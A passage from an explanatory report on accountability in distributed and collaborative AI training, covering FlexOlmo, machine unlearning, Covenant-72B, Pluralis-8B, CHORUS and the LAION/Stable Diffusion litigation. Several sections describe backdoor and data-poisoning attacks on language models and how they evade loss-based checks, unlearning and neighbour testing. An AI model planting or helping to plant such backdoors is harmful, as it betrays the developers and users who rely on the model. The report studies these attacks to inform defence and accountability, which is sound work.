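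If an owner leaves a model with averaged layers, deleting its expert doesn't remove its influence on those layers. If the developer had kept every owner's version of the layers, it could recalculate the average without that owner and then retrain the router, which takes relatively little data. Morrison and colleagues were interested in upgrades that need less compute and did not test withdrawal, but they did replace single experts successfully. A better code expert raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed the other scores by no more than about 2. A poisoned expert could be replaced in the same way, but replacing a poisoned public base model would currently require every owner to retrain its expert.

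Whatever the model's design, a developer can't recall copies that have left its control. The Allen Institute published FlexOlmo for anyone to download, so an owner that withdrew from a model like this would depend on every user to delete the module. Withdrawal is more effective when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, but it still doesn't remove answers that customers have saved or affect other models trained on those answers. It also doesn't compensate a patient who has already been harmed.

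The module itself can also leak data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 maths documents and had them continue each one ten times. A model trained on the maths data reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its maths expert and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on them. These rates are probably near the upper end for this system, because the maths collection was the smallest and the expert's training made three passes over it. The risk may be acceptable for a newspaper, but 1.6% would be a serious breach for patient records. The researchers recommend differential privacy for sensitive data.

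### Why machine unlearning is a weak substitute

Most existing models have no removable modules. To remove one holder's data, a developer can retrain the model from scratch without it, which works but can take as much computation as the original training. Machine unlearning tries to get the same result with less computation by adjusting the finished model. Its advocates often suggest using it to remove the effects of poisoning, as well as to erase personal data on request.

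Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under very favourable conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the original computing budget. The researchers tried several kinds of poisoning on a picture classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model, and no method removed every kind of poisoning.

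Some methods worked well against damage to overall accuracy. In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures had cut the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean pictures raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained from scratch. The same method generally failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. Gradient ascent, which tries to reverse the effect of the bad examples, reduced the classifier to random guessing in the accuracy test.

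Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so a small compute budget isn't enough to reverse the change. The second is that poisoned examples move the model in a direction that clean examples hardly affect. This second explanation fits the 250-document experiment, where extra clean text did little to weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger.

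A failed removal can also look successful. Auditors often check unlearning by testing whether the model still behaves as if it had been trained on the deleted examples. In the picture test, most methods did well on this check even though traces of the poison remained. The researchers found these traces by adding faint, known noise to some training examples and later measuring whether the model still responded to it. A data holder who withdraws should therefore ask how the developer tested the removal.

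In practice, the developer does not have a complete list of the poisoned examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data had been manipulated, even full retraining failed if the developer could identify only 80% of the bad examples. One method removed a particular backdoor when only a tenth of the bad examples had been identified, so partial knowledge is sometimes enough. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied widely with the attack and its setting. Removing all the data from a suspected holder avoids the need for a list, but it removes good data too, and it fails if somebody else also supplied poisoned data.

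Withdrawal can be part of an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds harmful examples to the training data, along with others that cancel their effect, so the model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the canceling examples, which triggers the attack. Two colluding owners might try something similar with modules. A developer that allows withdrawals should retest the model after each one, as it would before a new release.

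The table compares what these approaches can establish. Retraining is included because it is the standard against which researchers judge unlearning.

| Approach | What it can prove | To whom | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeilFL | That one registered member repeatedly broke the size or duplicate rule | The consortium and readers of the public log; for a failed size check, they rely on the aggregators' signatures | Two aggregators that don't collude, the issuer, the log's operator and most members of both committees |
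| Data attribution | Nothing conclusive; it estimates how much a holder changed a chosen score | Whoever runs the calculation | The participants, the aggregator, and whoever chose the method and the test |
| FlexOlmo | That a behaviour disappears when one owner's module is switched off | Anyone who has the model and knows the trigger | The coordinator, to label the modules correctly and keep the shared layers frozen; every user, to delete a withdrawn module |
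| Machine unlearning | Usually only that the model passed a particular removal test | The developer and its auditors | The developer, and whoever identified the data to remove |
| Retraining without one holder | That the new model learned nothing from that holder's own submissions | The developer, and outsiders if they can check the training records | The developer, and the other holders, to train again on unchanged data |

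## Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B: training with anonymous compute providers

Anyone with suitable hardware could join over the internet to help train Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Participants could leave at any time and stay anonymous, identified by a number on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The developers had no list of who they were, whereas VeilFL's issuer keeps a directory of members and a FlexOlmo coordinator knows who trained each module.

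Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Covenant AI, describe the model in *Covenant-72B* as the product of the largest joint pretraining run over the internet. The model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

At least 70 participants took part. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips, so the participants were probably businesses more often than hobbyists. INTELLECT-1's developers approved each participant, so they at least knew whom to ask if something went wrong. INTELLECT-1 never used more than 14 machines at once.

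On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B was therefore years behind the best models of 2026, and its capabilities were little cause for alarm. But it showed that anonymous compute providers could train a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

### What the participants did and what the developers decided

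A round of training went as follows.

1. Each participant, or peer, downloads its assigned share of the text.
2. It trains its copy of the model for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
3. It picks out the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 numbers, rounds them coarsely and saves the remainder for later rounds. This makes the update more than 146 times smaller.
4. It uploads the update to online storage that the other participants can read.
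5. A program called the validator scores the updates and selects at most 20.
6. Every peer downloads the selected updates and averages them, so all of them start the next round from the same model.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in a round and the validator selected 16.9.

Covenant-72B's developers made nearly all the decisions that shaped the model, although nobody needed permission to contribute a computer. They chose the text, mostly web pages from a public collection, and hosted it themselves. They set the limit of 20 contributors and adjusted the learning rate when participation fell. They did the final fine-tuning, on 14.8 billion tokens, outside the open network. This makes Covenant AI the natural candidate for "provider" if the EU AI Act applies to the model.

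Lidin and colleagues don't say who ran the validator. This omission matters because the operator decided whose work entered the model. A dishonest operator could have admitted an accomplice's updates or shut out a competitor.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

The scoring system, Gauntlet, comes from *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which describes an earlier open training run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Peers in that run earned tokens with real market value, in proportion to how useful their updates were. Payment attracts people with spare computers, but it also gives them a reason to fake the work.

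Gauntlet's main test uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The validator measures the loss on a small batch of text, applies one peer's update, and measures again. If $w$ is the current model, $\Delta_k$ is peer $k$'s update and $L(w; B)$ is the loss on batch $B$, the improvement is

$$s_k = L(w; B) - L(w + \Delta_k; B)$$

The validator makes this comparison both on text it had assigned to the peer and on other text. Training on a document usually improves a model's predictions of that document more than of others, so an honest peer's update should help more on its assigned text. A peer whose update helps more on the other text receives a negative score. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

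| Peer | What it did | Improvement on assigned text | Improvement on other text | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trained on its assigned text | 0.020 | 0.012 | Accepted |
| B | Copied A's update | 0.012 | 0.013 | Negative score |
| C | Sent random numbers | −0.300 | −0.300 | Rejected |
| D | Trained on its assigned text and some poisoned documents | 0.019 | 0.012 | Accepted |

A copied update should help about equally on both kinds of text, so B might pass a single comparison by luck. To save computing, the validator also tests only some of the peers in each round, on a small amount of text, which makes the scores noisy. It therefore keeps a ranking across rounds with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games somewhat like chess ratings. It also runs quick checks on every peer to see whether it is responding and whether its copy of the model is up to date. The validator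 combines the ranking and the checks into a final score, which it uses to select the round's contributors.

Selected updates were then scaled relative to their median length. If five updates have lengths of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 900, the median is 3, and shrinking the last one to that length gives it no more influence than a typical update. Unlike the cap on Gboard's phones, this scaling happened after the peers submitted their updates, so they could not skip it. Each peer still had far more influence than a phone, because with at most 20 contributors, one update made up at least a twentieth of the average, compared with 1 part in 6,500 on Gboard.

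Gauntlet can therefore catch peers that do no work, copy others, train an outdated model or send damaging updates. These are the obvious ways to cheat for money and to ruin a model's general quality.

### Why a backdoor can pass the loss test

Peer D in the table poses a different problem because it does its assigned work but also adds documents that plant a backdoor. The validator's text almost certainly doesn't contain the trigger, so the loss on that text would hardly change, no matter how large the batch is.

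The extra work could be small. In each round, a peer trained on 30 × 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 11.8 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, or 3.6% of that. An attacker could fit all of them into one round and train honestly on the other 96%.

That might not be enough to plant a lasting backdoor. Averaging would dilute the update, compression would discard or delay parts of it, and months of later training might weaken what remained. The 250-document experiment also tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. But a peer that stayed for many rounds could repeat the attack while being paid for its honest work. Lidin and colleagues report no test of Gauntlet against a deliberate backdoor.

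Covenant-72B would be easier to investigate than Gboard. Its developers published intermediate versions of the model, which would again help an investigator date the backdoor. If somebody had kept the updates from that period, the investigator could apply them one at a time and look for the one that strengthened the backdoor. Each round would have about 17 updates to test, instead of the thousands that Gboard's secure aggregation hides. A backdoor planted gradually by several peers would be harder to trace. Even a successful search would yield only an identification number, and Lidin and colleagues note that these numbers can change owners.

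### Pluralis-8B: one part of the model for each contributor

Every Covenant-72B peer held the whole model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a system that splits up the model instead. Their company, Pluralis Research, used it between 14 May and 23 June 2026 to train the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens of educational web text.

The contributors supplied 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards. The machines belonged to 176 operators, many of whom the researchers didn't know personally. Only about 60 machines could take part at once. The system refused 99.98% of the 3.3 million requests to join, usually because the run was full.

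| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Anyone with at least eight B200 chips | Anyone with an accepted graphics card and a fast enough connection |
| Contributors at once | Up to 14 machines | Up to 20 selected per round | About 60 machines, plus Pluralis's own |
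| What a contributor's machine held | The whole model | The whole model | One of five middle stages |

The model's 32 layers are divided into seven consecutive stages. A program called a trainer sends a passage of text to a machine in the first stage, which returns intermediate numbers. The trainer forwards these to a machine in the second stage, and so on until the last stage predicts the text and calculates the error. Corrections then pass through the same machines in reverse order, and each machine uses them to adjust its own layers. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and they average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps to keep the copies similar.

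Contributors could join only the five middle stages, where they received streams of intermediate numbers but not the input text or the model's predictions. An honest contributor therefore had almost no way to notice poisoned text or a dangerous capability. Any law that requires compute providers to watch for such things would have to take this into account.

Pluralis could have put the whole model together at any time, because it alone ran the first and last stages, kept four machines in each middle stage, did all the averaging and saved regular copies of every stage. Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights" (the complete set of parameters), but this was true only of the contributors. The researchers acknowledge that this run was not decentralised and needed Pluralis's own machines.

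Pluralis also controlled admission through a service called the Authorizer, which checked each machine's hardware and connection, and whether its software was unaltered. The Authorizer then issued a short-lived credential, so Pluralis could expel a machine by refusing to renew its credential. The software check serves much the same purpose as Gboard's attestation token, but is probably easier to defeat on a computer that its owner fully controls.

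Agora monitors for unusual errors and failures, but Avraham and colleagues describe no test of each contribution like Gauntlet's. Their robustness experiments involve machines that are slow, crash or lose their connection. A machine that works reliably but deliberately sends harmful numbers would be a harder test.

### A backdoor planted from one stage

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a party that holds only one stage of a model can plant a backdoor. The researchers divided a language model with 1 billion parameters into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker held the second stage and could not see the text. Afterwards, the model answered 94% of unsafe requests that included the trigger, compared with about 20% for the same model without the attack.

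Further safety training lowered the attack's success rate to about 60%. The loss on held-out finance data hardly changed during the attack, so a loss-based check like Gauntlet's would probably not have detected it.

Pluralis-8B differed from this experiment in ways that should make the attack harder. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker started with a finished public model and could prepare the backdoor in advance, whereas Pluralis trained its model from scratch. The attacker was also alone in its stage, while a contributor to Pluralis-8B shared its stage with about 15 other machines, and averaging would have diluted its changes. The experiment shows that a participant who holds only part of a model can still do harm, but it doesn't measure the risk to Pluralis-8B.

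### Who could test, correct or withdraw the model

Covenant AI and Pluralis could both have tested their finished models for safety, but neither technical report contains a safety evaluation. Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B on knowledge, reasoning, maths and following instructions. They did not report how it responds to dangerous requests or whether they looked for backdoors, although they released a chat version to the public. Avraham and colleagues judged the Pluralis-8B run mainly by its speed and training loss. The lack of a safety evaluation is easier to excuse here, because they wanted to demonstrate a training system and did not turn the model into a chatbot.

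Covenant AI can also correct its model by training it further and releasing a new version. It can't withdraw the old one, because every peer had a complete copy during training and the company later published the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

Pluralis was in a stronger position during its run, because no contributor could use the model without the first and last stages. But Avraham and colleagues want future models to have no central operator, to belong collectively to the people who train them, and to have parameters that cannot be extracted from the network.

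Suppose that they succeed, and that 16 independent machines hold each of the seven stages. An outsider could still test the model by sending it questions, if the network allowed this. Anyone scanning the parameters, with a tool like the one Microsoft is developing, would need the cooperation of at least one machine's operator in every stage. So would anyone retraining the whole model to remove a fault.

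Withdrawal would be even harder in one respect, because the model would keep working as long as one machine in each stage stayed online. A regulator who shut down 100 of the 112 machines might not stop it. Withdrawal would be easier in another respect, because the model would stop working everywhere if all 16 machines in any one stage deleted their copies. A model that anyone can download cannot be withdrawn this way. However, the owners would have little reason to agree to the deletion, because they would lose their income from the model.

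A developer that adopts such a design chooses to give up control over the model. As with an aggregator that masks updates, it is hard to see why that choice should excuse the developer from responsibility, especially if it could have kept a complete copy for testing. Once the model has no operator, the developer may also be the only party an injured person can find.

### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

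Open networks can also take part in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. In this stage, a language model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The machines can exchange answers as text, which takes far less bandwidth than exchanging updates.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested what happens when some of those answers are malicious. In the main experiments, one of four participants was an attacker, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker's answers earned full marks from the scoring program but contained something unwanted, such as an irrelevant phrase or a reference to untrusted code. The honest participants' models learned to produce the same unwanted content. The attacks succeeded in up to 100% of answers after as few as 50 rounds of training. The least successful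 attack, which involved the untrusted code, still worked more than half the time.

The scoring program rewarded contributions only for what it measured, and Gauntlet might have the same kind of flaw. Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. One checks whether the shared model could plausibly have written each word of an answer, and the other uses a separate language model to judge the whole answer. Together, the defences stopped every attack except one that taught the models to write needlessly long answers.

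The judge needed a lot of compute, with 14 billion parameters to supervise models of 1.5 billion, and it rejected about a quarter of the good answers in a separate test. The researchers did not test the defences against an attacker who knew about them and adapted. The attacker's 25% share is also high for a large network, and some of the attacks failed when the attacker contributed much less.

### CHORUS: neighbours test one another

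*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, September 2026) presents CHORUS, a defence that tests how a contribution changes the model's behaviour rather than its loss. CHORUS is designed for organisations that fine-tune a model together without a central server. Each participant trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and exchanges it with a few neighbours.

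The researchers simulated 16 participants with three neighbours each, using models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. One participant planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger. Without a defence, the backdoor spread to participants who had never seen a poisoned example. Among the attacker's neighbours, it worked 48% to 63% of the time on average, depending on the model and the data. In one setting it stayed almost invisible for about ten rounds and then spread quickly, so an early inspection would have missed it.

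With CHORUS, each participant checks whether an adapter imitates refusals too readily, and whether it seems to have memorised a particular refusal, before using it. Everyone who received the same adapter then compares results. This cut the average success rate among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2%, about the same as if they had known who the attacker was. The participants wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters, but the whole process took 3.0 to 4.1 times as long.

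These are impressive results for a narrow problem. CHORUS looks for refusals, so it might miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code. It would also be hard to use in a run like Covenant-72B, because a model still in pretraining has not yet learned when to refuse.

CHORUS also assumes that most of every participant's neighbours are honest. That is reasonable for a group of hospitals that have checked one another's identities. In an open network, one attacker could join under several identities. If each participant has three neighbours, two false identities would be enough to outvote an honest participant. Behavioural tests may therefore work best in projects where the members' identities are already known.

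### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant-72B's peers registered through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work in its own cryptocurrency. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI announced on 9 April 2026, about a month after presenting the model, that it was leaving the network. The company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly keeping control of a network that nobody was supposed to control. Dare alleged that Steeves had stopped payments to Covenant AI's projects, interfered with its discussion channels and infrastructure, and sold tokens to pressure the company. Dare and Steeves had earlier co-authored the paper that introduced Gauntlet.

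The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied most of this the next day. He said he had no power to stop payments. He had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's three projects because, he claimed, they were not running, and such sales affect payments in the same way whoever makes them. He did not respond to the broader accusation that he controlled the three-person group that manages the network's upgrades.

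The dispute matters for responsibility. If Steeves had effective control, he might have been able to stop a dangerous training run by cutting off its payments, and a court could ask why he had not. If he didn't, nobody at Bittensor may have been able to stop one, though large investors would still have had some influence, since their sales reduce what a project's participants earn.

Dare said that Covenant AI would continue its training work elsewhere, so an injured person would still have had a company to claim against. The peers had been paid for each round and had no continuing duty to the project. No one could require them to keep their records or help repair the model.

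## Stable Diffusion: one model, several countries, and a dataset others had built

Nearly everyone who contributed to Stable Diffusion is publicly known, unlike the anonymous peers who trained Covenant-72B. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written descriptions, and its first public version came out in August 2022. Its contributors worked for a non-profit, a university research group and several companies in at least three countries. People who complained about the training data could easily find these parties, but it was much harder to establish which of them was responsible, and under which country's law.

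### Who did what, and where

Some of the best evidence comes from a lawsuit that the picture agency Getty Images brought in London against Stability AI, the British company most closely associated with the model. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025), the judge had to work out who had made each version and who had released it.

| Party | Based in | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
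| Common Crawl, a non-profit | United States | A public archive of web pages |
| LAION, a non-profit | Hamburg, Germany | LAION-5B, a list of links to pictures, with captions |
| CompVis, a university research group | Heidelberg, later Munich, Germany | The design, and the training of the first versions |
| Runway, a software company | United States | A researcher who helped to lead the work |
| Stability AI | England | Funding and access to computers; later versions of the model |
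| Amazon Web Services | United States | The computers, at a location outside the UK |

The design came first. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), by the German researchers and a colleague at Runway, described a more efficient kind of diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, so they can start from pure noise and gradually produce a new picture. Earlier ones worked directly on the pixels. The researchers compressed each picture into a smaller set of numbers and removed the noise there, which took much less computing.

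Stability then gave two of the university researchers remote access to a computing cluster it rented from Amazon. It also hosted LAION on the same cluster for free. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the Munich group with leading the project, with support from LAION and others. Rombach joined Stability as head of research that autumn.

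LAION wasn't a data holder in the usual sense, because it published only links to pictures on other people's websites. The people who trained the model had to download the pictures themselves. Anyone could use LAION's list without an agreement, so LAION had no control over who trained on it or how.

### How LAION chose 5.85 billion links

*LAION-5B* (2022) presents the dataset as a way to open up research that had depended on private collections. LAION's software took pictures and their captions from Common Crawl and kept the pairs that matched. To measure the match, it used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that converts a picture into one list of numbers, $u$, and a caption into another, $v$. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

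$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

If each list had two numbers, a picture at (3, 4) and a caption at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while a caption at (4, −2) would score 0.18 with the same picture. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26, which removed about nine tenths of the candidates. It also published estimates of how likely each picture was to have a watermark or be sexually explicit.

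To calculate these scores, LAION's software had to download and open every picture at least once. That bears on what LAION could have checked, and the download was itself an act of copying.

### The Stanford report and the withdrawal

On 20 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them.

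Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so Thiel could not download the dataset's images to check them. He started with entries that LAION's own software had rated very likely to be unsafe. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint of a picture and compares it with fingerprints of known illegal images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which has the authority to handle such material, verified matches. Thiel thought his count was too low because many links had stopped working and no fingerprint list is complete.

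About one in 1.8 million entries was suspect. Somebody inspecting pictures at random would have to look at about 5.4 million for a 95% chance of seeing one. A list of fingerprints makes the search practical, but only for images the authorities already know. No comparable list exists for the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment, so a developer would find those much harder to remove.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, within days of the report. On 30 August 2024 it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from the Canadian centre, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and Stanford, more than twice the number that outside bodies had confirmed for Thiel. The partners supplied fingerprints of links and images, so LAION did not need to handle the images. People who still had the old list could compare it with the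 new one and delete the entries that LAION had removed. LAION could not make them do so, and it could not delete images that others had already downloaded.

### Who could have checked, and who did

LAION had the first opportunity. Thiel started from LAION's own unsafe ratings, which it had published more than a year and a half before his report. It had also been warned in October 2021, when Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe described pornographic and abusive content in LAION-400M. LAION lacked the fingerprint lists, which their keepers share only with organisations they approve, but it got help from those keepers in 2024 and could have asked in 2022.

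A check by LAION would not have been enough, because the owner of a website can change the picture behind a link. Whoever downloads the pictures for training has the last chance to inspect them. For Stable Diffusion, that was the researchers and Stability. According to Stability, a copy of every picture was stored on Amazon's servers before training began, so software could have compared fingerprints then.

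The developers did filter the pictures, but for other purposes. Each version came with a model card, a short description of the model. According to Smith, the card for v1.2 records a watermark filter, and the technical experts in the case thought that later versions had probably used one too. The cards for v1.1 to v1.4 warn that the training data contains adult material, but only the card for v2.0 adds that the developers had used LAION's ratings to remove some of it. So the developers apparently tried to remove watermarked pictures before they tried to remove sexual ones. The v2.0 filter was strict and probably removed many of the illegal images too, though it wasn't designed to.

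Amazon had the files on its machines but little reason to look at them. US federal law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it but does not require them to search for it. Searching every customer's files would also raise serious privacy problems.

An outsider eventually did the check, and he could do it only because LAION had published its list. Developers who keep their training data secret avoid this kind of scrutiny, and Stability moved toward secrecy. The model cards for SD XL, its 2023 series, no longer record how it trained the models. A standard documentation format would at least show which checks someone had run.

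Other large collections from the web probably have the same problem, and it would be unfortunate if LAION alone suffered for it because it was open. But being open did not remove the need to check the list, because LAION was giving it to people who would download from it automatically, many of whom were less able than LAION to recognise the danger.

### The models already trained

Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on the old one. Thiel concluded that the illegal images probably had some influence on those models, but that the models might be able to produce such material largely by combining what they had learned about children with what they had learned about sex. Removing the confirmed images and retraining would therefore not have solved the whole problem. A developer would also have to control which lawful pictures are used together to train a model.

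Stability had already trained a replacement, version 2.0, from scratch with new training data and a stricter filter, and launched it in November 2022. But Stability said that people had downloaded the first versions more than 200,000 times by October 2022, and it could not take those copies back. Machine unlearning would have offered little reassurance either, because it often fails to remove the effects of chosen training examples.

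Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on v1.5 unless the models had safeguards. Runway had released v1.5 in October 2022, as Stability pointed out when journalists asked about the report. In August 2024 Runway removed it from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and described the removal as the planned retirement of old research models. By then many people had copied v1.5 or built other models on it, so it was still available, though less convenient to obtain.

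### Paying for the computers

In the London case, Getty argued that Stability was responsible for v1.1 to v1.4 even when people downloaded them from the university group's pages. Its evidence looked strong at first. Before the launch, Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, had written to possible backers about "our" image model and told Amazon that "we" were training it. Stability had paid for the computers and announced the release on its website.

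Smith rejected the argument. She read the messages as those of collaborators and noted that Stability's announcements linked to the university group's pages rather than Stability's own. The licence named "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors" as the copyright owners. On its page, the group thanked Stability for a "generous compute donation" and called the model's parameters research artifacts, unsuitable for products without further safeguards.

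Stability's responsibility for the model therefore depended on how a user had reached it.

| Version and route | From | What the model card disclosed about training data | Was Stability directly responsible for the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 to v1.4, downloaded from the university group's pages | August 2022 | LAION-5B, which contains adult material | No |
| v1.4 on DreamStudio, Stability's own website | August 2022 | The same | Yes |
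| v2.0 and v2.1 | November and December 2022 | A subset of LAION-5B, with a filter for unsafe content | Yes |
| SD XL | 2023 | Nothing about how the model was trained | Yes |

Two weeks before the public release, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, warned the collaborators that if the research model and the commercial service shared a name, people would blame the service for whatever someone made with the unprotected research model. He suggested a different name for the research version, but the collaborators kept the same name for both.

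The ruling does not protect every party that merely supplies computing power. In English law, a party is not *directly* liable for directing, commissioning, procuring or paying for someone else's infringement. It can still be jointly liable as an accessory, for example by procuring the infringement or by pursuing it as a common plan, but Getty had expressly confirmed that it was not making that claim. The UK Supreme Court held in 2024 that an accessory must know the essential facts that make the act wrongful. That test creates a poor incentive, because a funder that asks nothing about the training data would be in a better position than one that asks.

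### Kneschke v LAION: the dataset maker's own copying

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found one of his pictures in LAION's dataset and sued. The case concerned the copy LAION made when it downloaded the picture from a stock agency's website to compare it with its caption, not the links in the dataset.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. German law, following a 2019 EU directive, allows research organisations to copy works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer to find patterns). The court considered building a dataset to be part of scientific research because others can use the dataset to produce findings, even though building it produces none. The court also found it irrelevant that companies could use the dataset, since LAION gave it away for free.

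Kneschke also argued that LAION's ties to industry disqualified it from the research exception. The exception does not cover an organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. LAION had accepted computing resources from Stability, which then used the dataset. The court found no proof of decisive influence or preferential access. The finding is reasonable, because everyone got the dataset on the same terms. A consortium that let its sponsor see the data first could easily lose the exception.

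On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It held that LAION could also rely on the general exception for data mining, which covers commercial users but lets owners opt out. The agency's terms of use had prohibited automated copying, but the court found that machines in 2021 could not properly read the prohibition because it was written in ordinary prose. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

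Neither decision covers the people who trained models on the list. The exception that covers LAION's own copy does not extend to people who use the link, so each later user who downloads the picture needs a legal basis in the country where the download takes place.

### Getty Images v Stability AI: training somewhere else

Getty originally claimed that Stability had copied millions of its pictures to train the model. Stability accepted that the training had used at least some of them, but Getty dropped the claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK, and UK copyright law does not cover copying abroad. Stability had always maintained that the training ran on Amazon machines outside the UK. Smith did not need to decide the point.

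Getty then relied on a rule about imports. It works as follows.

1. A person infringes copyright by importing an "infringing copy" into the UK for business, if that person knows or has reason to believe that it is one.
2. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.
3. Training the model in the UK, Getty argued, would have infringed its copyright. The model was therefore an infringing copy when British users downloaded it, even though it contained no pictures.

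The rule suits a shipment of pirated books printed where printing them was legal. Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a model. But Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the claim failed because the model's parameters were not infringing copies. In her view, a thing that has never contained a copy of a work cannot be a copy of it, however it was made.

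Under Getty's reading, Britain would in effect impose its training rules on every developer in the world whose model reached a British computer. Under Smith's reading, a developer can avoid those rules by renting machines in another country, and British photographers have no claim at home over either the training or the import. I think her reading fits the words "infringing copy" better, but it leaves an obvious gap for Parliament to consider.

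Getty did win its trade mark claim to a limited extent, because the court found that some versions of Stable Diffusion had generated pictures with Getty's or iStock's watermark. This claim could succeed wherever the model was trained, because it concerned what British users saw on their screens.

Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* concludes that the judgment did very little to clarify whether training on copyright works is lawful. Getty appealed, and in 2026 it asked the Court of Appeal to find that Stability had infringed its copyright in the UK, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal will not decide the training claim, which Getty had given up.

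### GEMA v OpenAI: a copy inside the model

On 11 November 2025, a week after the London judgment, the Regional Court of Munich took a different view of what a model can contain. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests.

The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics. It considered the memorised text a copy in the legal sense, even though it existed only as probabilities spread over the models' parameters, because a user could retrieve it. The court also found that the data mining exception, which permits copying to analyse works, did not cover lasting storage of whole lyrics. It held OpenAI responsible for the answers, rather than the users who typed the requests. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed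 with the ruling.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its photographs, whereas GEMA could show that the model in its case output its lyrics. Memorisation also varies from work to work. The technical experts in the London case agreed that a network can learn general patterns and memorise particular items at the same time, and that memorisation happens mostly when an item occurs many times in the training data. They cited research that had found memorised pictures with between 200 and 3,000 duplicates. They also agreed that Stable Diffusion had learned to reproduce Getty's watermark. If a photograph appeared only once in the data, the model would probably contain nothing that a Munich court could treat as a copy of it.

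The Munich approach partly closes the gap left by the London ruling, but only for works that a model has memorised. Under that approach, the model contains a copy of each memorised work, so the work's owner can object to copies made or kept in Germany, wherever the training happened.

### The EU's highest court

*Like Company v Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian operator of news sites complains that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advisers, delivered a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, but the court had not given judgment by the beginning of December.

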